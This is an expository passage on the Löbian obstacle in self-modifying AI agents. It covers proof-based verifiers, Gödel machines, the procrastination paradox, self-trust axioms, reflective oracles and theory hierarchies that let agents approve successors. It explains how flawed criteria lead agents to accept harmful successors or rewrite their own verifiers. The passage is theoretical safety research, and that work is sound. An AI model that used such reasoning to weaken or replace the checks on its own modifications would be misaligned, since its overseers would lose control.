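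*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives the same obstacle outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics have an operator for "the agent knows P" that obeys the same three rules as □ in the proof of Löb's theorem. They also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, written □P → P for every P. If such a logic can also express self-referential sentences, Löb's argument makes every sentence provable. For belief, the argument needs only the assumption that the agent never believes a contradiction.

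### An agent with a fallback

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents have a goal that they either achieve or don't. The agent in Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) instead compares expected utilities. It has a safe default and departs from it only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.

The agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a. An action includes both what the agent does in the world and the internal state it leaves itself in, so rewriting its code is an action like any other. EU(o, a) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observing o. The agent never has to calculate this number. It only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory, so that it can prove things about it. The design has three parts:

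- The *fallback policy* gives a default action, fallback(o), for every observation. The default can be to do nothing.
- The *suggester* is a program that looks for something better. It returns either an error or an action a with a proof, in a theory T, that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)). This is the *target inequality*.
- The *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the default action.

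Nobody has to trust the suggester. If T is sound, every action that passes the verifier is at least as good as the default, so the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares relate the design to Ben Goertzel's description of a safe AI as "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback policy keeps the agent from being destructive, and the suggester is meant to make the agent beneficial.

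Now suppose the suggester proposes an action a that turns the agent into a successor of the same design. The successor has its own suggester, a fallback policy fallback′ and a theory T′. Let o′ be its observation, succ(o′) the action it takes and EU′ its expected utility. The target inequality follows if T proves three things:

1. EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, succ(o′)) over the possible observations o′, weighted by their probabilities. (The full formula has one more term, for the case in which the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down.)
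2. The same average with fallback′(o′) in place of succ(o′) is at least EU(o, fallback(o)).
3. For every o′, EU′(o′, succ(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)).

By the third condition, the average in the first is at least as large as the average in the second, which is at least EU(o, fallback(o)). The first two conditions are assumptions about the environment, namely that the action installs the successor and that the successor's default is no worse than the original's.

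The third condition states that the successor does at least as well as its own default. We just argued the same thing about the original agent, so the parent should be able to repeat the argument in T:

- From the successor's source code, T proves that for every o′, either succ(o′) is the default action, or T′ proves EU′(o′, succ(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)).
- If succ(o′) is the default action, both sides of the inequality are equal, and the condition holds.
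- If T′ proves the inequality, the inequality is true.

The last line depends on a *soundness assumption*, which Fallenstein and Soares state as follows: for every formula φ(n) about a whole number n, T proves that, for all n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. There are finitely many actions and observations, so numbers can encode them.

When the agent and its successor use the same theory, the last line of the argument fails. The soundness assumption implies that the successor's theory T′ is consistent, and if T′ is the agent's own theory T, a consistent T cannot prove this. For example, if both agents use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the parent cannot justify the rewrite in this way. One can construct a theory that assumes its own soundness, but that theory is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, it also proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's default,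 which would make the default the worst possible policy. This absurd theorem corresponds to the proof that Refuser is a winner.

In the chocolate problem, PA has no proof of any kind that Prover is a winner if PA is consistent, whereas in the suggester-verifier model only the general argument fails. There are finitely many observations and the suggester always returns an answer, so a parent with unlimited time could run the successor's suggester on every observation and copy each proof it returns into its own proof of the third condition. But that means working out everything the successor will do, which the Vingean principle forbids.

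### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also changes its code only when it has a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes it as a proof-carrying gate, one that requires a proof with each modification. Fallenstein and Soares get something very close to it from their model by choosing a fallback policy of remaining a Gödel machine and continuing to search for proofs. They argue that the Gödel machine meets the obstacle twice.

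The problem first arises when a Gödel machine considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It cannot prove that the new machine's theory is consistent, because that theory is also its own. If the new machine has a slightly different proof searcher, it may find different proofs and so make different rewrites later. To show that these rewrites will be worth making, the present machine has to assume that what the new searcher proves is true.

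A Gödel machine can approve an exact copy more easily than Prover can, because it compares two versions and doesn't have to prove that either is good. Schmidhuber allows a relaxed test in which the new version only has to be at least as good as the old. If the switch itself loses no utility, a copy that provably runs step for step like the original passes this test, since equal behaviour gives equal utility whether or not the theory is sound. The same copy fails his main test, which requires strictly higher utility.

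The second obstacle is that the machine must compare a rewrite with staying unchanged. An inconsistent theory proves every target theorem. If the machine's own theory were inconsistent, its searcher might happen to find a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy, and staying unchanged would turn out very well. The machine can't rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any rewrite strictly better than staying unchanged. The relaxed test helps only if the rewrite is provably as good as anything the machine could adopt later.

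Their conclusion is too strong, because waiting can lose rewards that no later discovery recovers. Schmidhuber describes a machine whose initial problem solver spends a long set-up phase earning no reward, although the best strategy in its environment is to press a lever repeatedly. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. Each moment of delay loses a reward, so switching now is better even if the unchanged machine would find the best policy a moment later. The new program also needs no proofs to press the lever. The argument does apply when the comparison depends on what the old or new version would later prove, as it usually will if the new version is to go on improving itself.

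Schmidhuber wrote about the machine before anyone raised this objection. He revised his report in 2006, and Fallenstein and Soares cite Schmidhuber (2009). He does not appear to have published a reply.

His report does answer the related question of what prevents later self-changes from being destructive. He writes that the machine makes its first change only if it can prove the change useful in view of all the later changes it leads to, so a single proof covers every later generation. This addresses wrongful admission but makes wrongful refusal more likely, because those later changes will themselves depend on proofs in the same theory. His theorem that every rewrite is globally optimal assumes that the axioms are consistent. The designers can assume this when they prove the theorem, but the machine cannot derive it from its axioms.

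He also writes that probabilistic settings avoid certain consistency problems, since a prediction with probability below 1 does not contradict an observation of the opposite outcome. This deals with conflicts between axioms and observations, but the machine would still have to prove a claim about expected utility using a theory that does not prove its own soundness.

The designers can justify building the first machine by arguing that its theory is sound and that it acts only on proofs. The same argument supports a successor that uses the same theory, but the machine cannot make the argument itself.

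### What the refusal costs

Prover can still turn itself into Loner, Copier or any other program that PA proves to be a winner. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is too broad in stating that the obstacle forbids full certification of a successor, since Prover fully certifies Copier. But Prover can't approve a successor that judges further proposals as it does, by checking whether PA proves them to be winners. If it becomes Copier, it and its successors can accept only copies of Copier from then on. An agent that wants to keep its general criterion therefore can't modify itself, even to fix a bug.

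The parent can instead build a successor with a weaker theory, which the parent can prove sound. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the obstacle as a sequence of agents whose theories must get successively weaker, because each agent has to prove that building the next achieves the goal. Eventually the theories may be too weak to justify any further rewrite.

Each step down to a weaker theory also reduces what the agent can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones in response, and every strategy wins in the end. PA can prove this for each fixed height of hydra, but it has no single proof that covers all heights. PA together with the assumption that PA is sound can prove the general statement. If a parent with that stronger theory hands over to a successor that uses PA alone, the successor can't prove the general statement.

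Weaver suggests avoiding the problem another way, by letting the second agent think but not act. The second agent then serves as a theorem-proving assistant, and the first agent judges its results one at a time. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the agent could keep its theory, verifier and fallback policy fixed and replace its suggester without proving that the new one is better. The verifier would still check every proposal. But under this restriction the agent could never repair a fault in its verifier or adopt a stronger theory.

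## How self-referential criteria admit harmful successors

Prover refuses its copy because PA cannot prove that Prover is a winner. One way around this is to assume that the program is a winner and ask only whether the successor would then be one too. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* tries this with the following program, which we can call Presumer:

- Always answer yes to chocolate.
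- Accept Y if and only if PA proves that if Presumer is a winner, then Y is a winner.

Presumer accepts every program, including Refuser. It looks like an improvement at first because it accepts its exact copy and every program that Prover accepts. It accepts its copy because "if Presumer is a winner, then Presumer is a winner" is a logical truth, and it accepts the programs Prover does because it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

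### Why the condition always holds

Let C(Y) stand for "if Presumer is a winner, then Y is a winner".

1. By definition, a winner accepts only winners. PA therefore proves that if Presumer accepts Y, then C(Y) holds.
2. From Presumer's source code, PA proves that Presumer accepts Y if and only if □C(Y).
3. Combining these, PA proves □C(Y) → C(Y).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C(Y).
5. Presumer therefore accepts Y.

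The argument uses no facts about Y. Since Presumer accepts Refuser, it loses in two steps.

PA proves nothing false here. Presumer is a loser, so the first half of "if Presumer is a winner, then Y is a winner" is false, which makes the whole statement true for every Y. PA also proves that Presumer is a loser, since it proves both C(Refuser) and that Refuser is a loser. The soundness of PA protects Prover, whose condition is about Y alone, but not Presumer, whose condition assumes that Presumer is a winner, which its own choices can make false.

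Löb's theorem works here much as it does for FairBot, where a proof of cooperation causes cooperation. A proof of C(Refuser) causes Presumer to accept Refuser, which makes Presumer a loser and so makes C(Refuser) true.

As with Prover, checking Y's answer to chocolate first doesn't help, because Presumer would still accept Sponsor and lose in three steps.

Presumer accepts every winner, so a designer would find its fault only by testing it on losers. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* repairs the criterion by comparing how many steps X and Y take to lose.

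### An axiom of self-trust

Another way to make Prover accept its copy is to strengthen its theory. Prover needs □W(Y) → W(Y) for every program Y, and PA doesn't prove this when Y is a loser. The designers could switch to a theory T that contains PA and has the axiom □P → P for every sentence P, where □ now means provability in T itself. Gödel's method for self-reference makes it possible to write axioms that refer to their own theory. These axioms seem reasonable, since all they do is let the agent trust future versions of itself that use the same theory.

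But T is inconsistent. One of its axioms is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. PA proves 0 ≠ 1, so T proves every statement, and a version of Prover that uses T accepts every program.

Restricting the axiom to the statements Prover needs doesn't help. Suppose the designers add only □W(Y) → W(Y) for each program Y. By Löb's theorem, the new theory proves that every program is a winner, including Refuser. But PA proves that Refuser is a loser, so the new theory contradicts itself. The axiom for Refuser alone is enough to cause this contradiction. The contradiction's proof is short enough for an agent to find, because the proof of Löb's theorem takes only a few steps.

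According to *Self-referential theories* (2020), Lucas, Benacerraf, Reinhardt, Penrose and Putnam each gave a version of a related result, that an idealised machine that knows only truths cannot know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. Reinhardt conjectured, and Carlson proved, that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. This is little use to a self-modifying agent, which can read the copy's code when it considers a copy of itself. If it can't tell that the code is its own, its trust in itself gives it no reason to trust the copy.

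### The procrastination paradox

Trust in a successor's reasoning can lead to bad decisions even where no contradiction is in sight. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each moment the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next moment. It reasons as follows:

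1. If the agent waits now, then at the next moment it will either press the button or wait again.
2. It will wait again only if it has found an argument that someone will still press the button later.
3. Its arguments are reliable, so in that case someone will press the button later.
4. Either way, someone presses the button, so it is fine to wait now.

The agent waits. At the next moment nothing has changed, so it repeats the argument and waits again, and it never presses the button. Its argument at each moment relies on the argument it will find at the next, and it never has independent evidence that someone will press the button. This case has the same structure as Postponer's line of successors, and reading "eventually" as a least fixed point would exclude it.

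The suggester-verifier model can reproduce this reasoning. There are two actions, press and wait, and the default is to press. Pressing has an expected utility of 1, and waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth, so EU(wait) = EU(next action). To wait, the agent needs a proof that EU(wait) ≥ 1. Suppose its theory T has the self-trust axiom. Then T supplies the proof:

1. From the agent's source code, either its next action is the default, or T proves EU(next action) ≥ 1.
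2. If the next action is the default, the agent presses, and EU(next action) = 1.
3. If T proves EU(next action) ≥ 1, then by the self-trust axiom this is true.
4. In both cases EU(next action) ≥ 1, so EU(wait) ≥ 1.

The suggester can return "wait" with this proof, and the verifier will accept it. Because the suggester is deterministic and the situation never changes, the same thing happens at every moment, and the agent never presses the button. The agent was supposed to do at least as well as its default, but it does worse, since the default would have pressed the button at once.

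If the agent always waits, the equation for the value of waiting becomes EU(wait) = EU(wait), which every number satisfies. The agent therefore can't use the equation to work out that a line in which nobody presses is worth 0.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that T's inconsistency doesn't fully explain why it justifies a bad decision, because the informal reasoning doesn't depend on how the agent works, only on its trusting its successor's reasoning enough. They note that other formal versions of the argument revealed problems in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one using an endless series of theories and the other using probabilities.

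An agent's reliance on itself can also be circular even if its future is finite. A list of open problems in *Vingean reflection* describes an agent that faces a hard computation and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, take action a. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could apparently save time by taking a too. A commenter objected that a reliable predictor could then tell the agent that it was about to take a. The agent would conclude that a must be safe, since it takes only safe actions, and would take it, so the prediction would come true whatever a was. The commenter wanted a guarantee that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent had verified the action. The list now stipulates that the copy did not imitate anyone, or at least that the chain of imitation ends.

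### An endless series of theories

An agent can avoid having to prove its own theory sound if its successor uses a different one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a series of theories T₀, T₁, and so on, in which each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so agent n could use Tₙ to prove its successor's theory sound. The theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are unsound, as Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*.

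A better construction can't fix this, because of a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that Yudkowsky reports in *The Procrastination Paradox*. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all the theories have only nonstandard models.

A *model* of a theory is a collection of objects for which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the ordinary whole numbers. PA also has *nonstandard models*, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. A theory that has only nonstandard models must prove something false about the ordinary numbers, since otherwise those numbers would be a model of it.

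The button shows why the theorem holds. Assume a program can list the theories, since an agent could not use them otherwise. Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent presses it. Let B(n) stand for "some agent after agent n presses the button".

1. From the code of agent n + 1, Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 presses the button unless Tₙ₊₁ proves B(n + 1).
2. If agent n + 1 presses, then B(n) is true.
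3. If Tₙ₊₁ proves B(n + 1), then B(n + 1) is true, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. In that case B(n) is true too.
4. Tₙ therefore proves B(n), so agent n waits.

This holds for every n, so nobody ever presses the button. Every B(n) is therefore false, and each theory in the series has proved a false sentence.

T₀ can also prove, for each particular agent, that it waits instead of pressing the button. For example, agent 5 waits because T₅ proves B(5), and T₀ can verify that proof line by line. Yet T₀ proves that some agent does press the button. These theorems don't yield a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can cover only finitely many agents individually. But in any model of T₀, the agent that presses must have a number larger than every ordinary number, so the model is nonstandard.

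Consistency is therefore not enough for an agent to rely on its theory for goals like the button, but it is enough for some other goals. Suppose a theory that contains PA proves that no program in a certain line ever refuses chocolate, and the tenth program does refuse. If the programs run on ordinary computers, without an oracle, PA can prove the refusal by following their steps, so the theory is inconsistent. A consistent theory can't be wrong in this way, but it can still be wrong about a liveness goal like the button. Fallenstein uses this difference to build a series of sound theories that prove one another's soundness only for claims that a finite computation could refute.

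### Probabilities instead of proofs

Perhaps the trouble comes from requiring certainty. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define which of its own sentences are true, because such a definition would allow a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. In a paper excerpted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász write that the most popular response is to discuss truth in a separate language, and that another is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. They instead propose a language that can describe its own probabilities.

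Let P(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to a sentence φ, and let P('φ') be the expression for that probability inside the language. The system satisfies a *reflection principle*:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The system can be certain that its probability for a sentence lies within a range, however narrow, without being certain of the exact value. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The sentence is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. The system assigns it 30% and is certain that this probability is between 29.99% and 30.001%, but it gives a 30% chance that the probability is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is slightly above.

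The strict inequalities in the principle's condition are essential. A comment on *walkthrough of definability of truth in probabilistic logic* quotes a version with a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b as the condition. If a, b and P(φ) were all 30%, that version would require the system to be certain that P(φ) lies strictly between 30% and 30%.

A fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but not how to compute one. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that a solution would need a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent.

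The procrastination paradox also applies to this system, in what Fallenstein and Soares call almost the same form. Suppose agent n presses the button unless P(B(n)) is at least 99%, where B(n) again stands for "some agent after agent n presses the button".

1. Suppose P(B(n)) is below 99%. If an agent after n + 1 presses, then an agent after n presses, so P(B(n + 1)) is no higher and is also below 99%.
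2. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(B(n + 1)) is below 99%.
3. The system is therefore certain that agent n + 1 will press.
4. But then P(B(n)) = 1, which contradicts the assumption.

So P(B(n)) is at least 99% for every n, and no agent ever presses the button. If these probabilities are strictly above 99%, the reflection principle also makes the system assign probability 1 to each particular agent waiting, even though it assigns more than 99% to some agent pressing. T₀ has the same flaw, with proofs in place of probabilities.

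According to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the system also can't assign positive probability to the claim that its probabilities obey the laws of logic and that an inner version of the reflection principle holds. The post leaves open whether a weaker inner principle is possible. A commenter trying to break the procrastination argument suggested looking for one too weak to prove that the button's probability exceeds a given level.

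### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that toss coins and can consult the same oracle. It does not use a formal theory. Given a program M that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability p, the oracle answers yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

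*Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such an oracle exists. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle can answer yes half the time, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

This randomness makes the oracle less powerful than one might expect. It can't be used to determine whether an arbitrary program halts. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can approximate its answers ever more closely, although there may be no way to tell how close the approximation is. Researchers still use reflective oracles to study agents that reason about one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable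 Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to let the players in a game reason about each other's strategies without an infinite regress.

An agent could use the same kind of oracle to reason about its successors. For the button, we need a program to represent "agent n or a later agent presses". The program checks whether agent n presses and uses the oracle to stand in for the corresponding program for agent n + 1, since it has to halt and so can't examine every later agent. Let b(n) be the probability that this program outputs 1. Agent n asks the oracle whether b(n + 1) is less than 1, and if so, it must press.

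Suppose b(n) is less than 1. Then b(n + 1) is also less than 1, since it is no larger than b(n). Agent n therefore presses, which makes b(n) equal to 1, a contradiction. So b(n) = 1 for every n. Every agent's question then falls on the boundary, where the oracle may give either answer. It can tell every agent that a later press is certain, and then nobody presses. These answers satisfy the oracle's rules, because each program in the chain gets its value of 1 from the next.

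### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline gives the line of agents a last member. No agent comes after it, so a sound theory won't prove that a later agent will press the button, and the last agent presses it itself. If each agent's theory proves the next one's sound, all the earlier agents wait, correctly expecting a later agent to press the button. This delays the press until the last possible moment, which is good enough for a goal that doesn't depend on timing. But the last agent has to know that it is last, and many goals have no natural deadline.

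Suppose discounting reduces the value of a press by 10% with each moment of delay. Then EU(wait) = 0.9 × EU(next action), which is at most 0.9. Pressing now is worth 1, so a sound theory won't prove that waiting is as good. The equation for always waiting becomes EU(wait) = 0.9 × EU(wait), whose only solution is 0, the correct value for never pressing. Discounting doesn't fix the self-trust axiom, though, because the axiom makes the theory inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory still proves that waiting is better.

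Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting to reduce how much an agent has to trust its successor. In this version of their model, the agent compares the discounted utility of an alternative with that of its default, summed over all future moments. If the utilities and discount factors are computable, a finite computation can refute the claim that the alternative is at least as good whenever that claim is false, because at some point the default's accumulated utility exceeds the alternative's plus the most the alternative could still gain. The agent has to trust its successor only on claims of this kind, which a consistent theory containing PA proves only if they are true.

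The drawback of discounting is that it changes the agent's goal. A discounting agent treats any sufficiently distant outcome as negligible, so designers who care as much about a disaster in a thousand years as about one tomorrow would have to give the agent a goal they don't share.

Shrinking payoffs also don't guarantee that agents will trust each other when they should. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, agent n can quit for a payoff of 0, explode for a payoff of −10, or continue. Continuing earns 2⁻ⁿ plus the payoff from the next agent's choice, so it is best if everyone continues. Each agent goes through a list of actions paired with utilities and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least the listed utility.

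If every agent starts with "continue" and a utility below what continuing forever would yield, Löb's theorem provides a proof that they all continue, and they do. Suppose instead that the next agent starts by looking for a proof that exploding yields more than −10. Exploding doesn't, but an inconsistent PA would prove that it does, and PA can't prove its own consistency. The current agent therefore can't prove that the next one won't explode. If the current agent's list includes any utility above −9 and no higher than 0, it quits, even though the next agent would never have exploded. Cooperation between these agents isn't robust, because whether they trust their successors depends on the order in which they search for proofs.

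### The obstacle as a safeguard

If the suggester-verifier agent uses ZFC, the proof that waiting is as good as pressing fails at step 3, because ZFC has no axiom that its own theorems are true. Unless the suggester finds another valid proof, the agent takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

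An agent using ZFC presses the button only because pressing is the default. If the default were to wait, the agent could wait forever. Its verifier would accept a proposal to press, since no action has an expected utility above 1, but its suggester might never make one.

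## Criteria that accept copies without accepting everything

A repair has to let an agent accept successors that judge proposals the way it does, while still rejecting Refuser. Löb's theorem is an obstacle when the agent's theory would have to prove □P → P for some P that it doesn't prove. Some repairs avoid this by giving the successor a different theory from its parent's, and others by changing what the parent has to prove about the successor.

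### Handing over to a weaker theory

Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest repair, which goes back to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. It starts with a theory T₀. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that T₀ is sound, T₂ adds the soundness of T₁, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares use ZFC as T₀. Every theory in the series is then consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC can't prove it exists.

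For the chocolate problem, PA can serve as T₀. A version of Prover that uses T₇ accepts the version that uses T₆, because T₇ proves that T₆ is sound and therefore that the T₆ version accepts only winners. Löb's theorem causes no problem here, since no theory in the series proves its own soundness. But the T₇ version still refuses its exact copy, and after seven handovers the successor is the original Prover, which uses PA and can hand over only to programs like Copier.

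The designers don't have to fix the number of handovers in advance. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, recall that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman continued such series past all the finite stages. The next theory, T_ω, contains T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, so an agent that uses it can hand over to one that uses T₇ or T₁₀₀₀. In the same way, the first agent in the button problem could accept a successor with any countdown. The line of successors must still end, however far up the series it starts.

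An agent that uses T₀ can't rely on a successor's proofs in T₀. This seriously limits a self-improving agent, but it rules out endless procrastination, because the agent has to press the button itself or hand over to a program that it can show will press it.

### An infinite line of sound theories

An infinite line of agents needs either infinitely many theories or one theory that works for every agent. If there are infinitely many, they can't each prove the next one fully sound, because then all of them would prove something false about the natural numbers. A weaker property than soundness is *2-consistency*, which a theory has if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, a certain checkable condition holds". The claim that some agent presses the button has this form if agents press it whenever they lack a certain proof. *Descending sequences in reflection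 hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent.

Fallenstein gets an infinite sequence by asking for less. Each theory proves the next one sound only for statements of the form "for all times, a checkable condition holds". The definition is:

> Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

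If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes a proof that ZFC is inconsistent, and PA can confirm this for any particular n by checking it. So Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Although the condition about ZFC always holds, the theories would be inconsistent without it. PA can't prove the condition for all numbers at once, because that would be a proof that ZFC is consistent. PA therefore can't prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein notes that if it could, T₀ would be inconsistent, by a Löbian argument.

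The proof that T₀ is consistent also uses the condition:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in it. PA can check that n does, so the axiom of Tₙ adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Then Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on up to T₀. All these theories are consistent.
2. ZFC can carry out step 1. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.
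3. Now suppose T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can verify the contradiction, so by step 2 it proves that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. The added axioms are therefore true, and the theories are sound.

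Each agent's theory proves everything the next agent's does and a little more, so the theories get weaker down the line. But a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, the usual measure of its strength, can't decrease forever, so from some point on all the agents' theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectures that they have the same ordinal from the start.

Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", provided a computer could in principle check whether the world still exists at a given time. The chocolate problem also qualifies if the programs answer the chocolate question within a fixed time and accept a successor only after finding a proof. If such a program is a loser, this can be shown by a chain of acceptances ending in a refusal, along with the proof behind each acceptance. The version of Prover that uses Tₙ therefore accepts the version that uses Tₙ₊₁.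 It refuses its exact copy, but a copy with one number changed is nearly as good. A more serious limitation is that it can never move to a stronger theory. The sequence also doesn't help with liveness goals like the button.

### One theory with a counter

*Parametric polymorphism*, another of Fallenstein's methods, lets every agent in the line use the same theory. One way to set it up is to add to PA a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. The resulting theory T has an axiom for each statement φ(κ):

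> If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when κ is 5, then everything T proves is true when κ is 5, which is what they require when κ is 6. For a statement P that doesn't contain κ, T proves only that if κ > 0, then □P → P. T doesn't prove that κ > 0, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

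The program answers yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y can't lose in κ steps or fewer. It accepts its own copy. If κ is 0, the copy can't lose, because no program loses in 0 steps. If κ is larger, the axioms imply that whatever the copy accepts can't lose in κ − 1 steps, so the copy can't lose in κ steps. Since T's theorems hold for every value of κ, the program never accepts one that loses.

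The program even accepts a version of itself that uses T plus the axiom that T is consistent. If κ > 0, T already implies this axiom, and if κ = 0, there is again nothing to prove.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method, *model polymorphism*, in HOL4, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The designers could require every update to leave the replacement mechanism unchanged and to come with a proof that the rest of the new version is safe. They would then have to establish only once that the proof checker is reliable, but no update could improve the checker.

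Fallenstein and Kumar allow such updates by counting them. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals implies Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar prove that if such a proof exists, then the existence of t + 1 nested cardinals implies Safe(t, v). Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal, but installing v uses up one update, so the current version still needs only as many cardinals as updates. The same argument works inside the proof for the next update, so updates can continue.

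At the start, the designers have to assume that there are t nested cardinals for every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger axiom that set theorists use but that goes well beyond ZFC. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the derivation in about 1,800 lines of code and left the self-modifying system for future work. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and large language models makes it worth requiring proofs for self-modifications in programming languages too. If those modifications can change the proof checker, the designers will need a principle like Fallenstein and Kumar's.

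### Counting steps to a loss

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* keeps PA and repairs Presumer, which accepted Y if PA proved that Y is a winner provided Presumer is. The new program, which we can call Counter, compares how fast the two programs lose:

- Always answer yes to chocolate.
- Accept Y if and only if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than Counter.

More precisely, PA has to prove that for every n, if Counter can't lose in n steps, then Y can't either. One reader objected that Y could run Counter to completion and then refuse chocolate, which takes more steps than Counter does. But each step is a generation, so this Y loses in one step and Counter refuses it.

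Counter is a winner if PA is sound. It answers yes, so it can't lose in one step. Therefore, nothing it accepts can lose in one step either, so Counter can't lose in two steps, and so on for every number of steps.

Presumer failed because a winner accepts only winners, which gave PA the implication that Löb's theorem needs. With Counter, if it can't lose in n + 1 steps, then whatever it accepts can't lose in n steps, but the rule requires n + 1. PA therefore can't get from "PA proves that Y meets the condition" to "Y meets the condition", so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

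Counter accepts its exact copy, because no program loses in fewer steps than itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, so it would accept anything Prover accepts. Prover therefore can't lose sooner than Counter, so Counter accepts Prover as well.

Löb's theorem helps with a rewritten version. Suppose Counter₂ has a faster proof search and compares Y with Counter₂ instead of Counter. If PA proves that Counter₂ loses no sooner than Counter, then Counter accepts everything that Counter₂ accepts, so Counter₂ in fact loses no sooner than Counter. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this outright, so Counter accepts Counter₂.

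Surprisingly, Counter also accepts a version of itself with a stronger theory. Let PA⁺ be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and let Counter⁺ apply the same rule with PA⁺. PA can prove that Counter⁺ loses no sooner than Counter:

1. If PA is inconsistent, both programs accept Refuser and lose in two steps.
2. If PA is consistent, suppose Counter⁺ loses in k steps because it accepts some Y that loses in k − 1. Let Y* be a program that asks the oracle whether PA is consistent, then acts like Y if it is and like Loner if it isn't.
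3. PA⁺ proves that Y loses no sooner than Counter⁺, so PA proves the same about Y*.
4. By Löb's theorem, a proof in PA may assume that PA proves its conclusion, here that Counter⁺ loses no sooner than Counter. With step 3, PA then proves that Y* loses no sooner than Counter, so Counter accepts Y*.
5. Since PA is consistent in this case, Y* acts like Y and loses in k − 1 steps. Counter therefore loses in at most k.

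Prover can't make this argument because it has to show that the successor is good. Counter only has to show that the successor is no worse than Counter, and if PA were inconsistent, Counter would be very bad itself.

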